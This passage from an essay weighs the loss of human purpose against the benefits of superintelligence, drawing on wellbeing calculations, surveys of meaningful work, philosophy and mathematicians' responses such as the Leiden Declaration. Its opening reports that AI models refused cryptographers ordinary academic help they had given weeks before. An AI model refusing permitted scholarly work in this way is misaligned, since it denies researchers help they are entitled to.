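
The attempt to limit the danger soon affected human researchers. Paul Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that AI models were refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work on cryptography, including some they would have helped with only weeks before. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks the restrictions could be catastrophic for public research and hand control of the field to the US National Security Agency. The companies' unreleased models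 can do the work that the available models refuse. If no AI system could do it, the refusals might make human cryptographers more needed. Instead, academics could find themselves both outperformed and shut out, like the virologist whose machine won't explain its vaccines.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which AI produced in the same autumn, also answered a very hard mathematical question, but nobody can use it to steal from a bank. Even if every reader of the proof were trustworthy, mathematicians such as Aaronson would still miss being needed.

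Which mathematics is dangerous can change, however. OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption in theoretical computer science about how quickly any method can solve certain logic problems. According to CIRG, researchers have already used that result in somewhat faster attacks on structured lattices, the type that the US standards use. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had warned in September that public-key encryption, which protects messaging and web browsing, depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn.

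Bostrom writes that many physicists who entered the field for the joy of discovery found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A result that looks harmless can become dangerous years later, when someone finds a use for it. But if an AI proves a theorem that a mathematician had hoped to prove herself, her loss is the same whether or not anyone ever finds a use for the theorem.

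### An uncertain catastrophe and a likely side effect

Unlike the danger argument, the obsolescence argument is about what happens if things go right, so preventing a catastrophe can make obsolescence more likely. If there were a 10% chance that someone would misuse a superintelligence and kill everyone, and it would otherwise work well and take over all needed work, the chance of obsolescence would be 90%. Better security that reduced the chance of catastrophe to 1% would raise the chance of obsolescence to 99%.

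Security against extinction would still be well worth having, because survivors could look for new purposes and might take back some of the work they had given to machines, whereas extinction is irreversible. But it would be a mistake to treat the two costs as a single "risk from AI" and expect safety research to reduce both. A delay that gave engineers time to make AI safe could address the danger but would only postpone the loss of purpose.

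The two debates also involve different uncertainties. Hardly anyone doubts that a man-made plague would be terrible, so disputes about dangerous knowledge are mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether secrecy would prevent it. Better evidence about viruses, codes and the people who might misuse them could narrow those disputes considerably. It is fairly clear that a superintelligence that did everything well would leave people with much less useful work, so the dispute about obsolescence is over how bad that would be. More accurate forecasts of what AI will be able to do wouldn't resolve it.

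## Ways to weigh lost purpose against benefits

The fourth premise of the obsolescence argument is that the loss of purpose outweighs the benefits of a superintelligence, or at least counts against building one. Defending the stronger claim requires comparing benefits such as a cured disease with losses such as a vocation that no longer helps anyone. People disagree about how to make this comparison, and some think it is impossible.

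### One scale for both

Economists who study wellbeing often measure it in wellbeing-years. One wellbeing-year is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year, so a woman whose satisfaction rises from 6 to 7 for three years gains three. To count extra years of life on the same scale, they need a neutral point, the level at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) value an added year by subtracting the neutral point from the person's satisfaction in that year.

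Suppose a superintelligence lengthens the lives of 100 people but leaves some of them without a purpose. Every number here is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Extra life for each of the 100 people | 5 years |
| Wellbeing during those years | 5 points above neutral |
| People who lose their purpose | 60 |
| Loss for each of them | 0.6 points |
| Duration of the loss | 10 years or 50 years |

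The gain is 100 × 5 × 5, or 2,500 wellbeing-years. If the loss lasts 10 years, it comes to 60 × 0.6 × 10, or 360, about a seventh of the gain. If it lasts 50 years, it comes to 1,800, and people are still better off overall. The loss would equal the gain if each of the 60 people lost about 0.83 points for 50 years.

The assumed loss of 0.6 points is slightly smaller than the 0.7 points by which unemployment lowers life satisfaction. Nobody can predict how people would feel in a world without needed work accurately enough to tell 0.6 from 0.83. The result depends even more on how long the loss lasts. If people adapted within 10 years, each of the 60 would have to lose more than 4 points to cancel the gain, a drop that would make most contented people miserable. Two people who agree on the size of the loss could therefore reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about whether people would adapt.

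The result also depends on the neutral point. Dupret and Plant collected estimates that range from 0.56 to 6.05, with an average of 2.82. Much of the variation comes from how researchers ask the question. In one British pilot survey, people placed the point at which life stops being worth living at 1.26 on average, but the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30.

If the 100 people would rate their extra years at 7.8, a neutral point of 2.8 gives the 5 points assumed above. Other neutral points give very different gains.

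| Neutral point | Gain from the extra years | Loss per person, over 50 years, that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 3,620 | 1.21 points |
| 2.8 | 2,500 | 0.83 points |
| 6.05 | 875 | 0.29 points |

The loss of purpose stays at 1,800 in every row because it is the difference between two levels of satisfaction in someone who is alive either way. With the highest neutral point, the 50-year loss is more than twice the gain, although the lives being compared are the same in every row. Dupret and Plant find no number entirely satisfactory. A neutral point of 5 implies that it would be bad to extend the lives of the many people who rate their lives below 5, while a neutral point of 0 implies that even a life of constant agony couldn't be bad. They recommend that researchers show how much their results depend on the choice of neutral point.

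Timing can also change which is larger, the loss or the gain. People would lose their purpose soon, but most would get their extra years at the end of their lives. Dupret and Plant's formula allows for a discount rate, which gives later years less weight because the future is uncertain. If the extra years begin 40 years from now and each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the gain shrinks from 2,500 to about 700. The 50-year loss shrinks only from 1,800 to about 940, which makes it larger than the gain. The 10-year loss, at about 315, is still smaller than the gain.

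A more basic problem is that the scale measures only satisfaction. Taylor's Sisyphus, whom the gods drugged into loving his stone, might rate his life at 10. On this scale, a drug that made people content with useless lives would fully solve the problem of obsolescence. Someone who thinks being useful has value beyond satisfaction could subtract extra points for its loss, but those points would come from her own judgement, not a survey. She could still use the calculation to work out how bad she must think the loss is for it to outweigh the longer lives.

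### What people give up for meaningful work

Researchers can ask people how much pay they would give up to do work that matters. In *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023) asked representative samples of working-age Dutch and German people for the lowest wage they would accept for a job, and varied how much the job benefited others. On average, the Dutch would accept 5.5% less pay for a more beneficial job, and the Germans 2.3% less. The Germans would give up 9.8% for a more flexible job, about four times as much. The journal version (2025) also concludes that only a minority would give up any pay for meaning.

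If these prices measured how much people value being useful, the fourth premise would be doubtful, because an economy run by a superintelligence could presumably raise everyone's income by far more than 5%.

However, these prices reflect people's views about fair pay as well as how much they value doing good. Around 20% of respondents wanted more pay when the job did more good, probably because they thought workers who produce larger benefits deserve a share of them, not because they disliked helping people. Dutch respondents who cared a lot about fairness would give up only 2.7% of their pay, compared with 9.6% for the others. A nurse who strikes for higher wages may value her work as much as a colleague who would do it for less, so pay is a poor measure of how much either would miss it.

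People also differ widely from these averages. Highly altruistic Germans would give up 9.7% of their pay, while the least altruistic wanted 4.7% more. Evidence from pay in actual jobs is also mixed. De Schouwer and colleagues cite Swedish records in which workers in environmentally sustainable sectors earn about 9% less than others, but also American census data in which non-profits pay no less than businesses for similar work.

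People may say one thing in a survey and do another when they choose a job. In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) therefore checked workers' stated preferences against their real job choices. According to De Schouwer and colleagues, that study also found that workers would give up only a small share of their wages for meaningful work. The low value workers put on meaningful work is therefore probably not just a product of hypothetical questions.

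But they are prices for a little more meaning in a world that already has plenty of it. A family with running water would pay almost nothing for another litre, though it couldn't live without water. Likewise, a clerk who chooses a dull job for 5% more pay can still coach a football team, look after his mother and change jobs next year. If machines met every need, he would lose the job, and neither the team nor his mother would need him in the same way. We can't tell from his choice between two jobs what he would pay to avoid that.

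The price might be much higher if needed work became scarce. In the Rohingya camps, where hardly anyone had a job, about half of the workers in the first experiment would have turned down an easier, paid activity to keep working unpaid. Some may have hoped for wages later, but the workers were much poorer than the Dutch and were willing to give up far more. People made rich by AI might also pay more for a purpose because they would have little else to buy.

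The trade-off between meaning and pay can shift even within one company. *Meaning at Work* (2025) reports on a randomised trial of a "Discover Your Purpose" programme among 2,976 of a company's white-collar employees. Over two years, low performers either left or improved, and the trade-off became flatter. If one programme can change it that much, the trade-offs people make today are a weak guide to how they would value meaning in a world where nobody needs a job.

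### Goods that no amount of comfort could buy

Some philosophers would object to trading purpose against other benefits at all. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect and the moral feelings, are higher than others. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if people who know both wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. Someone could argue that serving others or making discoveries is higher in this sense, so no amount of comfort or entertainment could make up for its loss.

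Taken strictly, this view implies that no amount of relief from pain can outweigh the loss of one person's purpose. Suppose a million people have a painful skin disease, and one dermatologist finds her life's purpose in treating it. A pill that cured all million patients would then make the world worse, which almost nobody believes. A defender could say that relief from pain is more important than ordinary comfort, but that would concede that something other than a higher good can outweigh a purpose.

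Illness also destroys higher goods. A teacher with dementia loses the ability to read and teach, and eventually to recognise her children. A composer who dies at 40 loses every purpose he had. So even someone who ranks purpose above comfort has to count the patients' purposes as well as the doctors', and a serious disease usually ends far more purposes than it gives to the people who treat it. Mill's view is a stronger argument against giving up useful work for entertainment than against giving it up for cures.

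It isn't clear by Mill's test that useful work is a higher good. Many of the Dutch and German workers must have had both more and less useful jobs, and most wouldn't give up any pay for a job that helped others more. Mill could reply that pay can buy higher goods too, such as a child's education, and that nobody in the survey had to stop helping people altogether.

A more moderate view is that everyone needs some minimum of purpose. No amount of comfort can compensate a person who falls below it, but above it, purpose can be traded against other goods. This would explain why losing the last thing anyone needs you for seems so much worse than losing one task among many. The dispute would then be about whether love, study and chosen difficulties could keep people above the minimum, as Knell and Rüther think they could for most people.

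But any sharp minimum brings back the dermatologist's problem. If she is just above the minimum, a tiny loss of purpose would take her below it, and preventing that loss would matter more than curing the million patients. A blurred minimum would avoid this, but only by letting enough relief from pain outweigh a small loss of purpose, even near the minimum.

### Would anyone add a disease?

People may overrate doing work that is needed because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar, then offered them a swap. About 90% kept what they had, though roughly half should have preferred the other gift. That could be harmless attachment, but other experiments suggest that people often judge an option to be better just because it is how things already are, which Bostrom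 and Ord call status quo bias.

They propose a test for it. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, the test asks whether decreasing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present amount is better than any amount close to it. Most amounts aren't, so she needs to explain why this one is.

Bostrom and Ord mainly apply the test to human intelligence, but it also works for illness. A person who regrets a cure because doctors would lose their purpose can ask whether she would add a disease to give more doctors a purpose. Nobody would do this. Unless she can explain why today's amount of disease is just right, her regret is a poor reason to oppose the cure. Scripter quotes a similar argument by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who says that if jobs were the only thing of value, people should smoke more and create more mental illness.

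One possible explanation is that change itself is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord accept that the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better, because switching would cost so much. They also imagine making everyone four inches taller. People would have to replace clothes, buildings and vehicles and would gain almost nothing, so leaving heights alone would be sensible. Similarly, a society could keep its present arrangements to spare doctors the loss of a vocation they trained for, without believing that the current amount of disease is ideal.

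This reply is sound, but it protects some kinds of work more than others. The harm from a transition happens once, while the benefits of a cure continue for as long as people would otherwise have had the disease. The disruption to bakers' lives might well outweigh the benefit of a machine that made only slightly better bread, but it is much harder to believe that the disruption to doctors' lives could outweigh the end of cancer.

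Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test that takes transition costs into account. To apply it to medicine, suppose an epidemic doubles the number of sick people, and a hospital brings in machines that treat exactly the extra patients, so its doctors are as busy as before. Years later, the epidemic ends. The machines could now treat all the ordinary patients, and treat them better than the doctors can. If the hospital should keep the machines running, it would probably have been right to bring them in without an epidemic. Anyone who would switch them off has to justify giving those patients worse treatment.

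A critic can also pass the original test by welcoming change in the opposite direction. Bostrom and Ord think Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass it, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Similarly, someone might think that people already need one another too little, and gladly live in a village where neighbours had to help with the harvest. Few people who praise such villages move to one, but her position would be consistent.

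The test is also less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. The best amount of illness is unlikely to be exactly the present amount, but it is more plausible that the best amount of human need lies somewhere between the present amount and none. Someone could welcome every cure medicine is likely to find in her lifetime and still think that a world where nobody needs anyone's help goes too far. The reversal test is therefore a strong argument against keeping a particular disease for the sake of doctors, but a much weaker one against keeping some needs for people to meet.

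Another reply is that things people already value have a special claim to survive. Scripter mentions the philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservative theory of value, which could support this reply. For example, a family might keep an old house that they could replace with a slightly better one, without thinking that the old house is the best possible size. Similar reasoning could justify preserving a craft or a scientific tradition, but it can't justify keeping an illness, because nobody values the illness itself.

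### The patient and the researcher

A scientist who would lose her vocation and a patient who would otherwise die may disagree about a cure because each knows what she stands to lose. One way to remove that influence is to have them choose without knowing who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that they assume an equal chance of being anyone. The philosopher John Rawls called this ignorance a "veil of ignorance" and thought that people behind it should give priority to whoever would be worst off.

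In a hypothetical town of 100 people, a disease will take 20 years of life from each of five residents. Those years would have been lived at 5 points above neutral, so each resident will lose 100 wellbeing-years. Two researchers have built their lives around studying this disease. If a machine cures it, each will lose 2 points a year for 30 years, or 60 wellbeing-years. A loss of 2 points is almost three times the average effect of unemployment, so this assumption is generous to the researchers.

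The cure gains 500 wellbeing-years and loses 120. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people can therefore expect to gain 5 wellbeing-years from it and lose 1.2. Rawls's approach also favours the cure, since the people who die early lose more than the researchers do. A researcher who opposed it would have to admit that she might well have chosen differently before she knew she was healthy.

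The same method can protect work that meets smaller needs. Suppose a machine bakes slightly better bread, which raises the satisfaction of 99 customers by a hundredth of a point for 30 years. Together they gain 29.7 wellbeing-years, while the baker loses 30 if her wellbeing falls by 1 point over the same period. On Harsanyi's approach, the loss barely outweighs the gain. On Rawls's approach, the baker should keep her bakery if losing it would leave her worse off than her customers, since no customer would notice much difference. Fairness therefore gives no general answer about whether to protect needed work, but it supports Lederman's suspicion that small acts of care differ from curing a deadly disease.

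Few people are only patients or only researchers. The researcher has a father with heart failure and will probably be ill herself one day. The greater conflict is between people who can wait and people who can't. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early superintelligence, and less to lose, than people who are young and comfortable. A 35-year-old professor who loves her job can wait ten years for a treatment, but an 80-year-old man with a failing heart probably can't. Bostrom adds that the case for speed becomes stronger if policy should give extra weight to the worst off.

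This gives people in rewarding jobs a reason to distrust their own sense of how bad obsolescence would be. Someone behind the veil would have to consider that she might be the man with the failing heart, or the toll collector, who would lose little of value with his job. She might also be someone not yet born, who would never have had a job to lose.

### Grief and the people caught in between

A person can reasonably mourn something and still think it is good that it has gone. Lederman describes villagers born in 1910 who did their laundry in public fountains and missed the gossip there, but lived to see their grandchildren grow up with washing machines. His wife's parents dried hay by hand as children and remember the picnics that went with it. Lederman expects to feel much the same about needed work. He thinks that love, new works of art and journeys to Mars could more than make up for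 its loss.

If he is right, grief is evidence that people have lost something they valued, but pessimists can't use it to show that automation is bad. A mathematician who mourns her field may be glad about every disease that AI has cured, so optimists can't show that her grief is confused, or that nothing was lost, by listing the benefits.

Scripter is more worried about the generation that lives through the change. He calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". If self-driving lorries replaced truckers within a few years, a woman who loved life on the road would suffer both. She would lose her job too quickly to prepare, and no other company would employ drivers.

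Optimists usually reply that people who lose their work could find meaning elsewhere, such as in family life, sport or a choir. Scripter answers that a source of meaning can exist and still be out of a particular person's reach. A designer who has spent 30 years on magazines may have neither the training nor the desire to sing, and what made him good at his work may make it harder for him to enjoy anything else. New jobs in another city might not help him either, and a basic income would replace his wages without giving him anything he wanted to do. Some people would manage the change easily, as Scripter admits, but others might never complete it.

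The argument is convincing for people who have built their lives around one occupation, but not for people born into a society that no longer revolves around paid work. In the earlier example, it supports assuming a long loss for the first generation and perhaps none for the next. Over four generations of 100 people, longer lives would add 10,000 wellbeing-years, while the first generation's 50-year loss would still total 1,800.

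The total changes greatly if every generation loses something by not being needed. If 60 people in each generation lost 0.9 points for 50 years, each generation's loss would be 2,700, which is 200 more than the gain, and the deficit would grow for as long as the arrangement lasted. How bad obsolescence is therefore depends more on whether people who never expected to be needed would be missing anything than on how much today's truckers suffer. They might not be missing anything on a subjectivist theory of meaning, but they would be missing a great deal on some objectivist theories.

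The speed of change affects the first generation most. Lederman points out that adjusting to the washing machine, dishwasher and air conditioner over a lifetime is different from going through a century of progress in five years. If automation took 30 years, many truckers could retire before self-driving lorries replaced them, and young people could choose other careers. Slower change would reduce the loss of purpose, but it would harm people who needed the benefits sooner.

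### Waiting to find out

Nobody knows how bad it would be to live without being needed. If a step can't be undone, it can be worth waiting until you know more, even if the step looks good on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose the 100 people from the first example think their loss of purpose is equally likely to be 360 or 4,000 wellbeing-years. They would gain 2,500 from longer lives either way. If they go ahead now, they end up either 2,140 better off or 1,500 worse off, an average gain of 320. If they could first find out which loss to expect, they would go ahead only if it was the smaller loss, and would gain 1,070 on average.

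But if they wait, some people will die before the benefit arrives. Suppose this reduces the benefit by 100 wellbeing-years for each year of delay. That loss occurs only if they eventually go ahead, which they will do half the time, so each year of waiting loses 50 wellbeing-years on average. Waiting is then better than going ahead at once if they can learn the answer in less than 15 years.

This reasoning only works if the loss is hard to reverse. If the 100 people could switch the system off, they could try it now and stop if they were unhappy. The loss of purpose is partly reversible. People could take teaching or baking back from machines, but they couldn't make a theorem unproved, and they would struggle to revive a craft after its last teachers had died. They might also be unwilling to give up the cures, even if they missed being needed.

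For waiting to be worthwhile, people must also learn something from it. A society in which everyone still depends on other people can't learn much about life without that dependence just by waiting. It might learn more from towns that automated early, or from people who retired young, though even they would be living among people who still worked. If waiting produced no such evidence, people would accept its drawbacks and then face the same choice with the same uncertainty.

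Death is less reversible than any loss of purpose. About 62 million people die each year, though a superintelligence wouldn't save all of them and might need years to save many. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 years by reducing everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. On those figures, building it would raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97%.

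Bostrom's calculation is about catastrophe, but it can be adapted to lost purpose because its formula includes the quality of life before and after. If there were no risk of catastrophe, 1,400 years of life would be better than 40 unless each year was worth less than a thirty-fifth as much as a year is now. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, losing a third of each year's value would cancel the benefit. For someone now 5 points above neutral, a third is about 1.7 points, more than twice the average effect of unemployment. By this count, a very severe loss of purpose could outweigh a modest extension of life, but hardly an extension to 1,400 years.

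Many people wouldn't count this way. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, so most people evidently don't think twice as many years are twice as good. When he allows for this in his model, the optimal delays are somewhat longer. He also considers only the interests of people who already exist. Future generations can't die while waiting for a superintelligence, so if they count too, the daily deaths are a smaller part of what is at stake, and any permanent loss of purpose is a larger part.

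In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic complains that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the calculation as a complete view, but thinks it could be one component of a better one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His fear is a serious objection to building a superintelligence soon, but it doesn't support the obsolescence argument, which supposes that the system is safe. If the system were safe, people who wanted to delay it to protect their purpose would have to justify the deaths during the delay by that purpose alone.

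In Bostrom's model of safety research, long delays make sense mainly when safety improves at a fairly slow but useful rate. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little. The same should be true of a delay meant to help people learn to live without being needed. A few years might be well spent if people used them to find out which kinds of work they would miss most, or to raise children who didn't expect a job to give them a purpose. If everyone carried on as before, the delay would only pass the same problem to a later generation, and many people would have died waiting for the benefits of AI.

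## Holding AI back to protect purpose

Slowing AI down would be worth the delay in cures only if it preserved people's sense of purpose. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, doubt that holding AI back is a good way to preserve it. They focus on self-esteem, which they define as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages. They include unpaid work because AI threatens that too.

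Cordasco and Véliz describe four reasons people have to be proud of their work. It can provide for them and their families. They borrow the political writer Charles Murray's example of a janitor who can be proud of supporting his family even if his job is dull. Work can also bring status. In Elena Ferrante's novel *The Story of a New Name*, Elena becomes a writer largely to impress her friend Lila, and her pride fades when Lila isn't impressed. Some people, like Sherlock Holmes, take pride in using abilities that few others have. And work can serve some further good, as a doctor's does when it saves lives.

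AI threatens some of these more than others. If a machine cleans better than the janitor and the state pays everyone a basic income, his family no longer depends on his wages. Elena's profession may lose its prestige if AI writes better novels, although readers might still prefer books by people. Holmes has the least to fear, since he could still enjoy solving cases and do it better than nearly everyone else, even if a machine were faster. A radiologist who looks for early signs of breast cancer can also stay proud of her skill, but if a machine finds more tumours than she does, reading scans herself is no longer the best way to help her patients.

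### Stopping AI, or keeping it out of people's jobs

One way to protect workers would be to stop developing AI. Nobody would know whether a machine could have outperformed a radiologist, so she could honestly believe her patients needed her. Cordasco and Véliz call this infeasible, because companies and countries have too little reason to stop, and the United States and China are unlikely to agree on a ban. They also think it would be too demanding, since people would have to give up advances that could relieve suffering. Many workers dislike their jobs and might be happier if machines did them.

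A ban might still protect self-esteem if countries agreed on one. But the protection depends on doubt about what machines can do, and in late 2026 there was less doubt than when Cordasco and Véliz wrote. If all AI development stopped, a mathematician such as Aaronson would still know that machines can prove theorems better than he can, while a plumber could still reasonably doubt that a machine would ever replace her. A ban would therefore do most for people whose work AI hasn't yet matched.

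The other way is to continue developing AI but keep it out of work that people identify with. Cordasco and Véliz think this would fail because workers would know that they owed their jobs to the policy. They fear that as AI improved, more and more jobs would become what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", or pointless employment. The janitor would realise that nobody needed his cleaning and his family didn't need his wages. The radiologist might even feel obliged to campaign for the machine that would replace her, because she wants fewer people to die of cancer.

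Someone could object that the janitor still cleans the floors and feeds his children. Cordasco and Véliz reply that he might feel as if he were living in a simulation, because others were preserving his role as a favour, and that this could humiliate him.

Another objection is that workers would fool themselves. The radiologist might persuade herself that the machines are inaccurate, or that patients would never trust them. Cordasco and Véliz accept that she might, but they think self-esteem is valuable in itself only if it rests on true beliefs. They compare protecting jobs for this reason to entering Nozick's experience machine in order to feel needed. They add that self-deception would protect people unequally, since studies have found that people in Asian samples flatter themselves less than people in Western ones.

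The reply about self-deception is convincing. The reply about humiliation rests on a guess about how the janitor would feel, and some existing kinds of protected work give reason to doubt that guess.

### Potters, runners and petrol attendants

The Japanese government pays about 2 million yen a year, or roughly $13,000, to each of the potters, weavers and other artists it recognises as Living National Treasures. Factories make bowls far more cheaply, and the potters know the state is helping to keep their craft alive, but the title is still a great honour. One explanation is that the government pays to preserve pottery that other people value. If it paid only because the potters would otherwise be unhappy, the money would be much more like the favour that Cordasco and Véliz describe.

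A marathon runner depends even more obviously on protection, since any spectator with a bicycle could beat her. The rule against bicycles doesn't embarrass her, because nobody needed her to finish quickly. She and the potter can both take pride in a rare ability and win status, so the claim that protection fails is too strong for these two sources of self-esteem. Cordasco and Véliz partly concede this when they say someone who loves a task for its own sake could still take pride in it.

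Their claim is much more convincing for the radiologist. If hospitals refused to use the machine, her patients would depend on her, and scans would go unread if she didn't come in. But she couldn't honestly believe that patients were better off with her than with the machine. If she cares about them, she can hardly be proud of a policy that lets some of them die.

The janitor's pride depends more on whether the state pays a basic income than on whether a machine could do the job. New Jersey has long forbidden drivers to pump their own petrol, officially for safety, so attendants there do what drivers in most other states do themselves. An attendant whose wages pay the rent is supporting her family, even though a change in the law could end her job. If the state paid her rent anyway, she would lose that reason for pride. A government could preserve it by refusing to pay a basic income, but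 it would be keeping families in need so that someone could provide for them.

Cordasco and Véliz may also overestimate how much people mind having a job created for them. Participants in the Austrian job guarantee knew that the employment service had created their jobs, and they still reported more recognition, though the trial was small.

Protecting a job is easiest to defend when the machine is hardly better than the worker. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, uses the term "so-so innovation", from the economists Acemoglu and Johnson, for automation that displaces workers without significantly raising productivity or quality. If a shop kept its cashiers instead of installing clumsy self-service tills, its customers would lose very little, and the cashiers would have little reason to think of their jobs as charity.

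### Play and excellence

Cordasco and Véliz would rather help people find self-esteem in other ways. They first suggest designing AI to work with people instead of replacing them, which would change jobs but keep them useful. They acknowledge that this may not happen. In one study they cite, radiologists did worse with AI advice because it made them more confident in their mistakes. Companies may also find it cheaper to do without workers, who ask for holidays and complain to their bosses.

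They then propose a life of play, based on Suits's account of games, and a life of excellence, based on Aristotle's idea that people flourish by practising virtues such as courage and wisdom. Games let people master something difficult, but Cordasco and Véliz think a life of nothing but games might feel "somewhat empty", because helping others may be the most important source of self-esteem. In a life of excellence, people would try to be excellent friends, parents and citizens. Without jobs, they would have time to follow politics closely, organise social movements and sit in citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people deliberate on public questions.

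A life of play would let people be proud of their abilities and would give some of them status. A life of excellence would also let them serve a further good. Neither would let the janitor provide for his family, but Cordasco and Véliz still think the life of excellence is as good a source of self-esteem as work.

That may be true of someone with close friends and a talent for politics, but there might not be enough public roles for everyone. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 had 99 ordinary members. Ireland would need about 40,000 such assemblies to give each of its roughly 4 million adults one turn. Scripter cites the business school professors Kim and Scheller-Wolf, who argue that jobs give people "platforms" they need to contribute much to society. A hospital supplies a nurse with patients, equipment and colleagues. If she leaves, she may want to help people just as much but have far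 fewer ways to do it.

Cordasco and Véliz admit that most people might never get to live such lives. AI might not end scarcity, and powerful people might play while women and minorities kept doing the care work. Machines might also take over the meaningful parts of work and leave people the dreary parts, which are harder to automate. Ranjit and colleagues similarly fear that a central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, but they think designers could reduce it by leaving authorship and final judgements to people.

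### A reason to go slower

*All Play and No Work?* is more favourable to restraint. It concludes that the threat to meaning gives people a prima facie reason to slow AI down, one that counts unless something outweighs it. This is compatible with Cordasco and Véliz's view that a complete halt is infeasible, since a slowdown needs less cooperation and gives up fewer benefits. The sharper disagreement is over what could replace work, since the article rejects a utopia of games, whereas Cordasco and Véliz rank both play and excellence above work.

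The article holds that superior AI undermines the value of human research just by existing. If so, slowing AI down would only postpone the loss, but the delay can still have a permanent benefit. Suppose people in some field make 20 important discoveries a year until a machine takes over. A ten-year delay lets them make 200 more, and the machine's arrival can't change the fact that people needed those discoveries when they made them.

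Protecting people's sense of purpose is a better reason to slow AI down in pure mathematics than in medicine, where patients would die during the delay. But the same general-purpose system may work in both fields, so slowing it down for mathematicians could make patients wait too.

Klainerman wants companies to build powerful tools for science and medicine instead of machines meant to surpass people in every intellectual capacity. O'Neill and colleagues similarly prefer "tool AI", meaning specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems, to agents that make decisions for them. With such tools, people would still choose the problems and decide what to do with the answers, but the tools could replace skills they were proud of. AlphaFold, which O'Neill and colleagues give as an example of AI that helps researchers, left biologists' skill at predicting protein folds largely unneeded.

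### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians have already tried to set their own limits. In September 2025 about 60 researchers, including philosophers and historians, met in Leiden to discuss the automation of mathematics. A smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed.

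The group asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for their results, and find and credit the earlier work behind them. It says that only people should be credited as authors, and that professional bodies should insist on peer review and might require a human description of a machine's central arguments. The group also wants governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing, and it wants companies that work with mathematicians to let their employees speak openly about company policy. It doesn't ask anyone to give up AI, though it suggests that preserving the values of mathematics may be "worth a delay in obtaining results".

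*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes the kind of conduct that worried the group. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a journal published the methods. Peer review and proper credit would mainly protect mathematicians' status, by making it harder for a company to claim their ideas in a press release. The group also wants mathematicians to choose their own research questions, which would help them use their abilities as they see fit, but none of these measures would make people necessary for proving theorems.

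The blogger profbachman complains in *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. The criticism is partly fair, since crediting people for a proof doesn't help anyone understand it. But until machines explain their proofs well, asking people to explain them gives those people useful work.

Members of the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which mathematicians launched that September, promise not to give commercial AI companies labour, advice or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing. The association says in its statement of aims that mathematical progress requires expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully. Its working groups are drafting policies for teaching, hiring and journals.

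Members can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members don't use AI to find proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* listed 808 people in early October 2026, 532 of them in the caucus. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reported 1,008 members by 21 October, 654 of them in the caucus. About two thirds of members had made this stricter promise on both dates.

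People in the caucus are a little like carpenters who use only hand tools. They can be proud of what they do unaided, and they may gain status if universities come to value unaided work. Since they chose the restriction, nobody is doing them a favour. But their promise doesn't reserve mathematics for people, because a company can still publish a proof of the theorem they are working on.

Refusing to help AI companies may not slow them down much either. As the Leiden group points out, computers can check formal proofs without human oversight, so developers can generate vast numbers of problems and train their models on the results.

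Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the association and the Fields medallists who signed the declaration of September 2026 both see mathematics as a test case for other professions. Some of those professions may be easier to reserve for people. *What will remain for people to do* argues that people could keep paid work that others prefer not to automate, or that seems to require a human's moral judgement. If defendants want a human being to judge them, a judge who keeps her job gives them something a machine can't. Her position differs from the janitor's because the law reserves her job for the defendants' sake rather than hers.

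### An AI that stays off the field

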